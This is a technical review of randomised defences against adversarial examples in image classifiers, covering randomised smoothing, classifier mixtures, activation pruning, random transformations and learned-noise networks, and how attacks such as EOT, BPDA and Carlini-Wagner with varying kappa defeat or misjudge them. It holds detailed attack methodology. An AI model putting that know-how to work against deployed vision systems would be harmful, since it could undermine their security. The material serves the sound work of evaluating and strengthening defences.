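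The smoothed classifier $g$ is deterministic. It gives an image the most common label among all possible noisy copies, and random sampling is needed only because there are too many copies to check. A certificate is therefore not evidence that unpredictability helps a defence. Several groups, including Pinot and colleagues in 2019, have shown that injected noise can provide provable robustness, but this does not establish whether a deterministic classifier could do as well.

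The strongest positive answer is the theorem on mixtures of classifiers in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. The theorem depends on the threat model, in which the attacker maximises the error rate minus a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input the attacker changes. The paper introduces the penalty because an attacker who faced none would move every input towards the boundary, and the defender could do nothing about it.

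The construction starts from any deterministic classifier $h_1$, takes the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier $h_2$ that does as well as possible against that attack. The defence uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The theorem holds when $\alpha$ lies between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1, where $\lambda$ is the attacker's penalty for changing an input. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. A perturbation that fools only $h_2$ gains the attacker at most 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so it isn't worth making. One that fools only $h_1$ gains 0.9 instead of 1, while the penalty stays the same. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the permitted range for $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can change every input within the budget without penalty. Most robustness evaluations assume this attacker.

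*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) aims to resolve the conflicting findings. It shows that when there are two classes and the attacker faces no penalty, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack. The paper also describes where to find this deterministic classifier, both for random choices among several networks and for noise added to inputs or weights.

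For any randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "class 1" for input $x$. If we draw a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, fix it for all inputs, and answer "class 1" whenever $q(x)>t$, we get a deterministic classifier. For an input that belongs to class 1, the attacker's best perturbation lowers $q$ to some minimum $m$. The randomised classifier then errs with probability $1-m$. The threshold classifier errs if $t$ is at least $m$, which also has probability $1-m$. The same holds for the other class. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers are therefore exactly as robust as the randomised one, so at least one of them is as good or better. A majority vote is the case $t=\tfrac12$. It isn't always the best threshold, but its error rate under attack is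 at most twice that of the randomised classifier, because the vote fails only on inputs where the attacker can make the randomised classifier err at least half the time.

The argument doesn't extend to three classes, where randomness can help even against an attacker who faces no penalty. Suppose three inputs, each from a different class, are placed so that the attacker can move any two of them to a common point but can't bring all three together. This happens, for example, with three points in a plane that are each 1.9 times the budget from the other two. A deterministic classifier must give one label at each meeting point. To protect one input, it must give that input's label at both of its meeting points, which exposes the other two, so at least two of the three inputs are always vulnerable. The best deterministic classifier therefore has an error rate of two thirds under attack, while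 one that picks at random between the two candidate labels at each meeting point has an error rate of one half. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, point out that most earlier theory covered only two classes, and use graph theory to study the general case.

Theory therefore leaves room for randomised defences, but the gain from the best-known defence built on it is hard to measure. *Randomization matters* combines an adversarially trained network, used 80% of the time, with a second network trained on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 55% under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Under an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack with a maximum $L_2$ distance of 0.8, the scores were 53% and 35%. The mixture lost three points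 of accuracy on unattacked images.

A simple calculation casts doubt on these figures. Suppose the attacker attacks only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single network, which was trained by the same method, its accuracy under PGD is 42%. Even if the second network classified every attacked image correctly, the mixture would score $0.8\times0.42+0.2=0.536$, slightly less than the reported 0.55. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same calculation gives 0.48, well below the reported 0.53. If the assumption about robustness holds, the adaptive attacks were weaker than an ordinary attack on one of the two networks.

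One likely cause is that an attack on a mixture usually follows the gradient of its members' averaged output. Where the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, even though a step either way would fool one member. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) sets a minimum standard for such attacks, which is that when every member classifies an image correctly, the attack must find a perturbation that lowers the mixture's average accuracy if one exists. An attack that relies on averaged gradients alone can fail this standard. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that existing mixtures have proved more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

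Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that a randomly chosen network is never easier to attack than the worst member of the mixture, because the attacker has to use the same perturbation against all the members and so can't do better than by attacking each one separately. Averaging the members' outputs into one deterministic classifier doesn't guarantee this, and they give an example with two linear classifiers in which the average is easier to attack than either. But for a mixture to be much harder to attack than its members, the networks must fail on different perturbations. If no perturbation fools both of two equally likely networks, the attacker succeeds at most half the time. Networks that differ this much are hard to obtain because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

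## Random pruning and random image transformations

Unlike randomised smoothing, most randomised defences have no proof of robustness, only evidence that certain attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine unproven defences published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Stochastic activation pruning and random resizing and padding were among the seven. Both depend almost entirely on randomness, so they show clearly how it affects gradient-based attacks.

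### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) switch off a random part of a trained network each time it classifies an image. Suppose a layer produces $m$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$. The defence assigns each one a probability in proportion to its size,

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and draws $r$ times from this distribution with replacement. An activation survives if it comes up at least once, which has probability $q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r$. The defence sets the others to zero and divides each survivor by its $q_j$, so that the expected value of every activation stays the same. It then does the same at the next layer.

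Pruning worked best when $r$ was about equal to $m$. At that setting, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time, one three times the average survives 95% of the time, and one a tenth of the average survives about 10% of the time. If the small activation survives, dividing by $q_j$ makes it about ten times larger. The network needs no retraining, but the system runs it many times on each image and averages the outputs.

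Dhillon and colleagues tested the defence on a CIFAR-10 network. Pruning lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Pruning raised accuracy against FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws, from 66.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, and from 56.4% to 72.7% when the attacker could change it by two.

They also ran an iterative attack that moved one level per step and averaged ten draws at each step. With a budget of four levels, it left the unpruned network 31.0% accurate and the pruned one 76.7% accurate. However, the attack took only one step for each level in the budget, so this result comes from four steps.

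At a budget of one level, the iterative attack takes a single step, so it differs from FGSM only in the number of draws. Accuracy was 82.0% with ten draws and 78.5% with 100, so the extra draws alone lowered it by 3.5 points. Dhillon and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling with more draws, but that pruning still helped at small budgets even with 1,000 draws. They estimated that 1,000 draws for a batch of 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors.

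### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) change the image and leave the network unmodified. Their defence enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

They used 5,000 photographs that all their networks classified correctly. For Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, the defence lowered accuracy on these images from 100% to 97.3%. The next table gives the defended network's accuracy on adversarial examples that an attacker built using the undefended network, without knowing about the resizing.

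| Attack | Ordinary Inception-v3 | With random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 of 255 | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| FGSM, budget 10 of 255 | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0% | 96.9% |

As with region-based classification, the two attacks that look for the smallest change did best on the fixed network and worst against the defence. Noisy gradients can't explain this, because the attacker computed every gradient on a network without randomness. Xie and colleagues attribute it to iterative attacks fitting their perturbations too closely to one network. Stopping at the decision boundary would have the same effect, and raising $\kappa$ would be one way to tell how much each cause contributes.

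Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence and build their examples on one fixed pattern, or on a small set of fixed patterns at once. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 32.8%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

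### Expectation over transformation

An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. The aim is to raise the expected loss over the defence's random numbers, and the gradient of an expected value is the expected value of the gradient. If $L(x,y;r)$ is the loss on the network fixed by draw $r$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(x,y;r)\big]=\mathbb E_r\big[\nabla_x L(x,y;r)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x L(x,y;r_i).$$

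A sample of $n$ draws is therefore enough to estimate the direction. Combined with PGD, EOT works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ new sets of random numbers, each of which fixes one deterministic network.
2. Pass the current image through each of these networks and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, including the effect of the random transformation.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.
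4. Use the average to take one PGD step.
5. Discard the draws and start again from the first step.
6. When the attack is over, classify the finished image on fresh draws.

EOT differs in the fifth step from the strongest attack in Xie and colleagues' own evaluation. That attack used the same few patterns throughout, so it produced perturbations that worked on those patterns and failed on others.

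Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack resizing and padding with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image on all ten random draws. An example that fools the defence on 90% of draws would meet this standard only 35% of the time. Accuracy still dropped from 32.8% to 0%, and the defence gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen for it.

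Guo and colleagues proposed another ICLR defence, which used random crops and patches taken from unattacked images. They considered secret random numbers particularly important, but the same approach reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% as well.

Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. This reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They criticised the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step, but they overlooked its iterative attack, although that attack was also very short.

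### A correction to the pruning result

The pruning figures describe a weaker defence than the original. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) later traced the error to Carlini's reimplementation of the defence for the attack. It classified each image with one pass through the network instead of averaging many. Matching the original accuracy of about 83% with a single pass required setting $r$ to twice the width of each layer. An activation of average size then survives 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the reimplementation pruned far less than the original defence.

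Against a correct version of the defence that averaged 100 passes, the EOT attack produced the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images at a budget of 0.031, even with more than 10,000 steps. Examples built on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the unpruned network's gradients were more useful than those of the defence itself.

Dhillon and Carlini therefore combined the two networks, using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the pruned network, so that the loss and the activations are those of the real defence. On the backward pass, the attacker computes the gradient as if nothing had been pruned. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

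The original conclusion that pruning adds no robustness was therefore right, but the attack that supported it doesn't work on the correct version of the defence. An evaluator who had tested that version with EOT alone would have wrongly concluded that pruning adds robustness. BPDA isn't a general remedy either. Dhillon and Carlini warn that its gradients are wrong by design and that it often makes attacks weaker.

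### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it.
- **Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.** Any classifier should fail if the attacker can replace the whole image.
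- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.

The second sign already appeared in Dhillon and colleagues' original results. At a budget of four brightness levels, adversarial examples built on the unpruned network lowered the defence's accuracy to 50.8%, while the direct attack left it at 76.7%. Dhillon and colleagues reported this and correctly attributed it to noisy gradients, but still presented pruning as an effective defence.

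Athalye and colleagues say that the five signs may not identify every case, and a defence with learned noise, discussed below, is a counterexample.

### How many draws an attack needs

Consider one pixel value, and suppose that its gradient averages $\mu$ over all draws and varies around that average with standard deviation $s$. Averaging $n$ independent draws leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides the variance by $n$, so the standard deviation falls to $s/\sqrt n$. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. If the noise is roughly normal, the average has the wrong sign with probability

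$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,|\mu|}{s}\right).$$

PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so this is also the probability that the pixel moves the wrong way. An $L_2$ attack takes a fixed-length step along the averaged gradient, and noise accounts for part of that length. If $|\mu|/s$ is the same for every pixel value and there are many pixels, the step achieves about $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/(n\mu^2)}$ times as much as a step along the exact gradient. The table assumes that $|\mu| = s/5$.

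| Draws averaged | Pixels that move the wrong way | Effect of an $L_2$ step, compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 30 | 14% | 74% |
| 100 | 2% | 89% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 99% |

A gradient from one draw gives the correct sign for each pixel only slightly more often than chance, but 100 draws give nearly all the signs correctly. Neither formula includes the total number of random patterns, so having 12,528 patterns, or many millions, doesn't protect a defence if their gradients mostly agree. For a given number of draws, accuracy depends on how large the noise is compared with the average gradient, so no fixed number of draws is right for every defence. If $|\mu|$ is only a twentieth of $s$, ten draws still give the wrong sign 44% of the time, and 100 draws give it 31% of the time.

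Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied the draws that the defence uses for its prediction as well as those used by the attacker. They consider defences that average the network's outputs. For a linear classifier, let $M$ be the lead of the correct class when the defence makes its prediction, and $G$ the length of the gradient of that lead. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. If $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees, the prediction stays correct as long as

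$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{G\cos\alpha}.$$

If the angle is 90 degrees or more, a perturbation in that direction never succeeds.

More draws in the attack make $\delta$ less random, which reduces the angle. The attacker can't reduce the angle to zero while the prediction is also random, because one perturbation can't match the best direction for every network the defence might draw.

More draws per prediction also reduce the angle, but they shorten the gradient by the same factor as they raise the cosine. In the example above, if the attacker averages 100 draws and the defender increases the draws per prediction from one to 100, the cosine rises from 0.18 to 0.80 and $G$ falls by a factor of about 4.6. Their product, which determines the attack's effect, stays the same.

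Däubener and Fischer tested this on six networks, using small clothing images and CIFAR-10, mainly with one-step attacks. Accuracy under attack fell on every type of network as the attacker used more draws. The number of draws the defender used had far less effect. Increasing it from one to 100 per prediction changed accuracy under attack by less than one point on five networks and by 3.3 points on the sixth.

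The pruning defence is consistent with this. Averaging 100 passes helped it mainly by allowing it to prune more without losing ordinary accuracy.

Däubener and Fischer also note that an attacker can either average the losses or average the outputs and then compute one loss. Both methods give the same gradient for the margin between two fixed classes but different gradients for cross-entropy, so an attack on a defence that averages its outputs should also average them before computing the loss.

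### The barrage of random transforms

After EOT defeated resizing and padding, some designers responded by adding more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak transformations into a defence known as BaRT. BaRT draws several transformations from a pool of 25, including noise, blurring and colour shifts, and applies them in random order with random settings. The idea is that a perturbation that survives some combinations will fail on others.

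Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT withstood PGD even after they had allowed for obfuscated gradients, with up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier defences. The factor is large partly because the earlier accuracy was so low. An automatically generated summary on NVIDIA's developer blog gives BaRT's accuracy under attack as 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. A 24-fold improvement would then imply an earlier accuracy of about 2.4%.

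Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) wrote in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the evaluation had used PGD with EOT, the best method available at the time. They argued that researchers still understood random defences poorly and had no reliable tools for measuring their robustness. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that breaking BaRT took three years and a complicated adaptive attack by Sitawarin and colleagues.

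Later tests contradict most of the original claim. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, attacked BaRT on four ImageNet networks using BPDA combined with EOT, with a budget of 4/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 5–11%, and AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, reduced it to 0–9%. Guesmi and Shafique were comparing BaRT with their own defence, so they had a reason to want it to fail, but the adversarial examples they found are still evidence against it.

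### More steps instead of more draws

Gao and colleagues asked whether EOT was needed to break the earlier defences. They began with a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 8/255, they compared ten steps of PGD at five draws per step with 50 steps at one draw per step. Both attacks need 50 gradients, and both made the classifier mislabel every image. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both succeeded 99% of the time.

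They then repeated published attacks on five randomised defences, including two later ones by Xiao and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. They kept the original code but used one random draw per step and changed the number of steps and the step size where necessary.

| Defence | With EOT: gradients per image, success | One draw per step: gradients per image, success |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000, 100% | 1,000, 99.0% |
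| Resizing and padding | 30,000, 100% | 200, 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000, 100% | 500, 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000, 100% | 40,000, 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000, 100% | 4,000, 96.1% |

The pruning result should be treated with caution because it comes from attack code that Dhillon and Carlini later found to contain a weakened copy of the defence. The other results support Gao and colleagues' main point, although EOT did slightly better against the last defence with the same number of gradients.

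Ordinary PGD can succeed because its steps also average over the random draws. In the earlier example, a pixel moves the wrong way on 42% of single-draw steps. If the true gradient stays the same and the steps are small, the pixel is on the wrong side of its starting value only about 4% of the time after 100 such steps. Ten steps with ten draws each use the same number of gradients and reduce this to about 3%. Most of this averaging is lost if a pixel can cross the whole budget in two or three steps, because its final position then depends mostly on the last few draws. This would explain why Gao and colleagues had to use smaller steps for three of the five defences.

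For resizing and padding, 200 PGD steps with one random draw each were enough for the attack to succeed. Gradient noise was therefore a minor obstacle, and the original attacks had failed mainly for other reasons. Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa=0$, PGD doesn't stop at the decision boundary. It also uses a new random pattern at each step, so it can't fit its perturbation to only a few patterns.

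EOT becomes more useful as the randomness increases. Gao and colleagues ran a targeted attack on the ImageNet classifiers from the randomised smoothing work, and decided each result by a vote over 500 noisy copies. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.25$, single-draw PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At $\sigma=0.5$, it succeeded 34.8% of the time after 1,000 steps, while 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time using the same number of gradients.

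### When the model learns to ignore the randomness

Stronger transformations make images harder to recognise, so designers usually train the network on transformed images to recover the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection. If a network gives the same label to an image and to every transformed version of it, a property they call invariance, then the transformations have no effect on its output, and an attack on the network without them works just as well.

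They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier for two equally common classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution around its class label, with a standard deviation of 1, and the plain classifier returns the input's sign. The defence adds a random shift with an average of 1. The classifier then learns in training to subtract this average, and a vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. The table shows the results of their formulas when the attacker can move each input by 0.5 and the random shift has a standard deviation of 1.

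| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of these, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random shift, no training | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random shift, with training | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Random shift, with training and a vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness on the inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, as in the third column. By that measure the random shift helps, but the benefit disappears as training and voting restore accuracy. Measured over all inputs, as in the last column, the random shift makes the classifier worse both with and without an attack. The shift appears to help in the third column because the defended classifier already gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, which excludes them from that measure.

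Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to the inputs of a network for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and tested the network before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised ordinary accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.3$ or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before training but succeeded far more often afterwards.

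The argument also applies to the older defences. Without retraining, Xie and colleagues' networks lost between 0.7 and 2.7 points of accuracy when images were randomly resized, so the networks must already have been nearly invariant to resizing. Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off units with equal probability, gave little protection. They suspected that training with dropout teaches a network to respond similarly whichever units are missing.

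However, training on ordinary images makes a network invariant to the transformations only on similar images. The network could still respond differently to each transformation of an attacked image, and a defence that achieved this would avoid the trade-off. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a goal for future work.

### A transformation defence from 2025

Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, DRIFT, places four small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and uses one, chosen at random, for each classification. The training preserves ordinary accuracy while penalising similarity between the gradients of different filters, with the aim of making the direction of attack differ from one filter to another. If averaging gradients works because they are similar, making them dissimilar should defeat it.

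Guesmi and Shafique's main adaptive test used 40 steps of PGD with five draws per step and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. With the filters applied, ResNet-v2 had 84.7% accuracy on ImageNet without an attack. Under attack, its accuracy was 53.8% with EOT alone and 60.2% with EOT and BPDA. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces correct gradients with approximate ones, and 53.8% is the better estimate of robustness. Guesmi and Shafique quote 60.2% in their discussion.

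They also varied the number of draws on another network, a vision transformer, and reported the results in an appendix.

| Draws per step | Accuracy, budget 4/255 | Accuracy, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 38.6% | 18.5% |

At both budgets, accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws, so even the lowest figures may be well above the true robust accuracy. To check for obfuscated gradients, Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss around an image, averaging 128 draws per point, but they averaged only five per step in their main attack.

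Because there are only four filters, an attacker can compute the gradient for each and average them exactly instead of sampling at random. This takes fewer gradients per step than the main test used. If the filters are equally likely, five random draws include all four only 23% of the time.

Averaging still works when the filters' gradients are at right angles to one another. With four such gradients of equal length, a step along their average is half as effective against each filter as a step designed for that filter alone. Gradients that pointed in opposite directions would cancel, but an attacker could then stop using the average, as with other mixtures of networks. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model are much harder to test, because each random draw requires many passes through a large network.

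## Learned noise inside the network: how the measured robustness falls as kappa rises

Parametric noise injection (PNI), Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb put noise inside the network and learn its strength during training. Random transformations, by contrast, change the image before it reaches the network, and the designer sets their strength. All three noise defences also use adversarial training, so the network learns from PGD examples while its weights or activations fluctuate. The Learn2Perturb paper tests all three with the Carlini-Wagner attack at five values of $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 5, PNI's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 0.8%.

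### Where the noise sits and how training sets its size

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add noise to the weights of a layer, to its activations or to the input image. If $v$ is the list of numbers that receives the noise, for example all the weights of one layer, then

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in $v$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights themselves. Training adjusts $\alpha$ by gradient descent, like any other parameter. The standard version adds noise to the weights and learns one $\alpha$ per layer, although later attacks in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) also cover versions with a separate $\alpha$ for each channel or each element.

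Noise makes the training images harder to classify, so ordinary training removes it. On ResNet-20, a small 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, no layer's $\alpha$ ended above 0.009, and PGD reduced accuracy to zero. With adversarial training, the noise survived mainly at the front of the network. The first five layers ended with values between 0.049 and 0.771, while 12 of the other 15 stayed below 0.01. The noise also has to be on while PGD builds the training examples. When Rakin and colleagues left it out of that step, one layer's $\alpha$ grew to 5.856 and accuracy on unattacked images dropped to 71%.

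Properly trained, PNI had 45.9% accuracy under seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone. It was also about one point better on unattacked images. But when Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off at test time, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, below that of the network without PNI. The drop was much smaller in a 56-layer network, from 46.3% to 41.6%. On the first network, the whole advantage depends on noise during classification, which could mean that the noise protects the network or that it hampers the attack. Building examples with the noise off and testing them with it on would help distinguish these explanations, but Rakin and colleagues tested transfer only to and from a separately trained network.

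Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, make every weight random. The network learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight and draws a new value from that normal distribution whenever it classifies an image. This is a Bayesian neural network, one that learns a distribution over weights instead of a single set. It has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network. The training loss includes a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$, which for one weight is

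$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12.$$

The first term grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so training can't remove the noise altogether. The defence classifies an image by averaging the class probabilities from 10 to 20 passes.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.035, Adv-BNN had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training alone. Their accuracy on unperturbed images was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3% respectively. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended network.

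Learn2Perturb, by Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), adds noise to the activations. Each activation in the chosen layers has its own noise level $\theta$. To keep these levels from shrinking, the training loss contains the term

$$-\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt\theta}{\tau},$$

which rewards larger noise. Its gradient is proportional to $1/\sqrt\theta$, so the upward push is strongest where the noise is weakest. The designers also set a minimum for $\theta$, and they let $\tau$ grow during training so that the push fades and the network can settle. The network first trains for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, without noise. After that, training alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed.

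On ResNet-18, the largest network Jeddi and colleagues tested, Learn2Perturb scored 56.1% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Adv-BNN scored 53.6%, PNI 49.4% and adversarial training alone 43.9%. The researchers attribute PNI's lower score to its noise, which kept shrinking towards zero during training.

All of these designs had to be trained with their noise rather than have it added to a finished network. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 at test time reduced a network to random guessing, and that the network had to be trained with noise to regain its accuracy. More noise improved robustness further but lowered accuracy on unattacked images, and the type of noise made no difference.

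### Accuracy at five values of kappa

Jeddi and colleagues ran the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with the Adam optimiser, a step size of 0.0005 and up to 1,000 steps per round. They allowed nine rounds of binary search for the constant $c$, between 0.001 and $10^{10}$. The next table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| $\kappa$ | No defence | Adversarial training | PNI | Adv-BNN | Learn2Perturb |
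|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 49.1 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 34.8 |

The two deterministic networks fail on every image at every setting, as expected when the attack has no limit on the size of its perturbations. At $\kappa=0$ the same attack barely lowers Learn2Perturb's accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues don't name the network they used for this test, but Learn2Perturb's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was between 83.6% and 86.1% on all the networks in their paper, so the attack lowered it by at most 2.5 points.

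At $\kappa=5$, the highest value tested, PNI has lost nearly all its accuracy and Learn2Perturb more than half. Learn2Perturb's accuracy fell by 10 points between $\kappa=1$ and $\kappa=2$ and by another 32 between $\kappa=2$ and $\kappa=5$, with no sign of levelling off. A higher $\kappa$ would probably have reduced it below the 34.8% measured at $\kappa=5$.

Jeddi and colleagues write that $\kappa$ "turns out to have a big effect" when a defence involves randomness, and they raised it to make the attack more demanding. But they conclude that Learn2Perturb beats the other defences by a wide margin at every value. If they had kept the default of zero, as Rakin and colleagues did when they tested PNI, the results would not have shown how fragile those accuracies were.

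Noisy gradients seem to matter much less here. In a separate test with PGD, Jeddi and colleagues averaged the gradient over 80 draws at every step, which left accuracy at 48.7% for PNI, 51.2% for Adv-BNN and 53.3% for Learn2Perturb. On ResNet-18, averaging lowered the three defences' accuracies by one to three points, while raising $\kappa$ lowered them by 49 to 66. These drops aren't directly comparable, because only PGD had a fixed budget. But if gradient noise were the main obstacle, averaging over 80 draws should have made a larger difference.

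### How the attack selects lucky draws

Stopping at the decision boundary can't fully explain the results at $\kappa=0$. If the noise spreads the margin evenly in both directions, an example with an average margin of zero would still fool the defence on about half of all fresh draws. Accuracy would then drop to roughly half its normal value, but Learn2Perturb kept nearly all of its normal accuracy. The attack's test for success probably explains the rest.

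Carlini's (2016) published code for the $L_2$ attack, *l2_attack.py*, runs the network once at each optimiser step. That pass supplies both the gradient and the logits that determine whether the current image counts as adversarial. The code subtracts $\kappa$ from the target's logit before looking for the highest one, so the image passes only if its margin is at least $\kappa$. In an untargeted attack, it adds $\kappa$ to the correct class's logit instead. If the image passes and is closer to the original than any earlier success, the code stores it and never classifies it again.

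Classifying each image once is enough on a deterministic network, because a second classification would give the same logits. On a randomised network, every step tests the image on a new draw of the noise. The distance term keeps pulling the image back towards the original, and an image close to the original can replace a more distant one that would succeed every time, even if it succeeds only once. The search for $c$ makes this worse, because a single success anywhere in a round makes the code treat that value of $c$ as large enough and try a smaller one, which moves the next round even closer to the original image.

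A stylised example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose the noise gives the margin a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the attack tests an image on 1,000 draws. The luckiest of these will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the attack accepts the image because its margin on that draw just reaches $\kappa$, the average margin is about $\kappa-3.2$. The probability of success on a fresh draw is then

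$$\Phi(\kappa-3.2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from the earlier model of margin against noise. This probability is about 0.1% at $\kappa=0$, 11% at $\kappa=2$ and 96% at $\kappa=5$. So the attack reports a success every time, while the defence, tested afresh, looks almost perfect at the default setting and nearly worthless at 5.

The measured accuracies in the table fall more gradually than the model predicts, as would be expected if the amount of noise differs between images or if the attack can't always reach the requested margin. In a real attack the image also changes from step to step, so the 1,000 draws don't all test the same candidate. The model does explain why accuracy barely changes between $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=0.1$, since a tenth of a logit is small compared with the assumed noise.

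A common response to a suspiciously low success rate is to run the attack for longer, but this makes the selected draw more extreme. The best of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Carlini's code tests 90,000 candidates per image by default, and the settings for the Learn2Perturb experiment allow 9,000.

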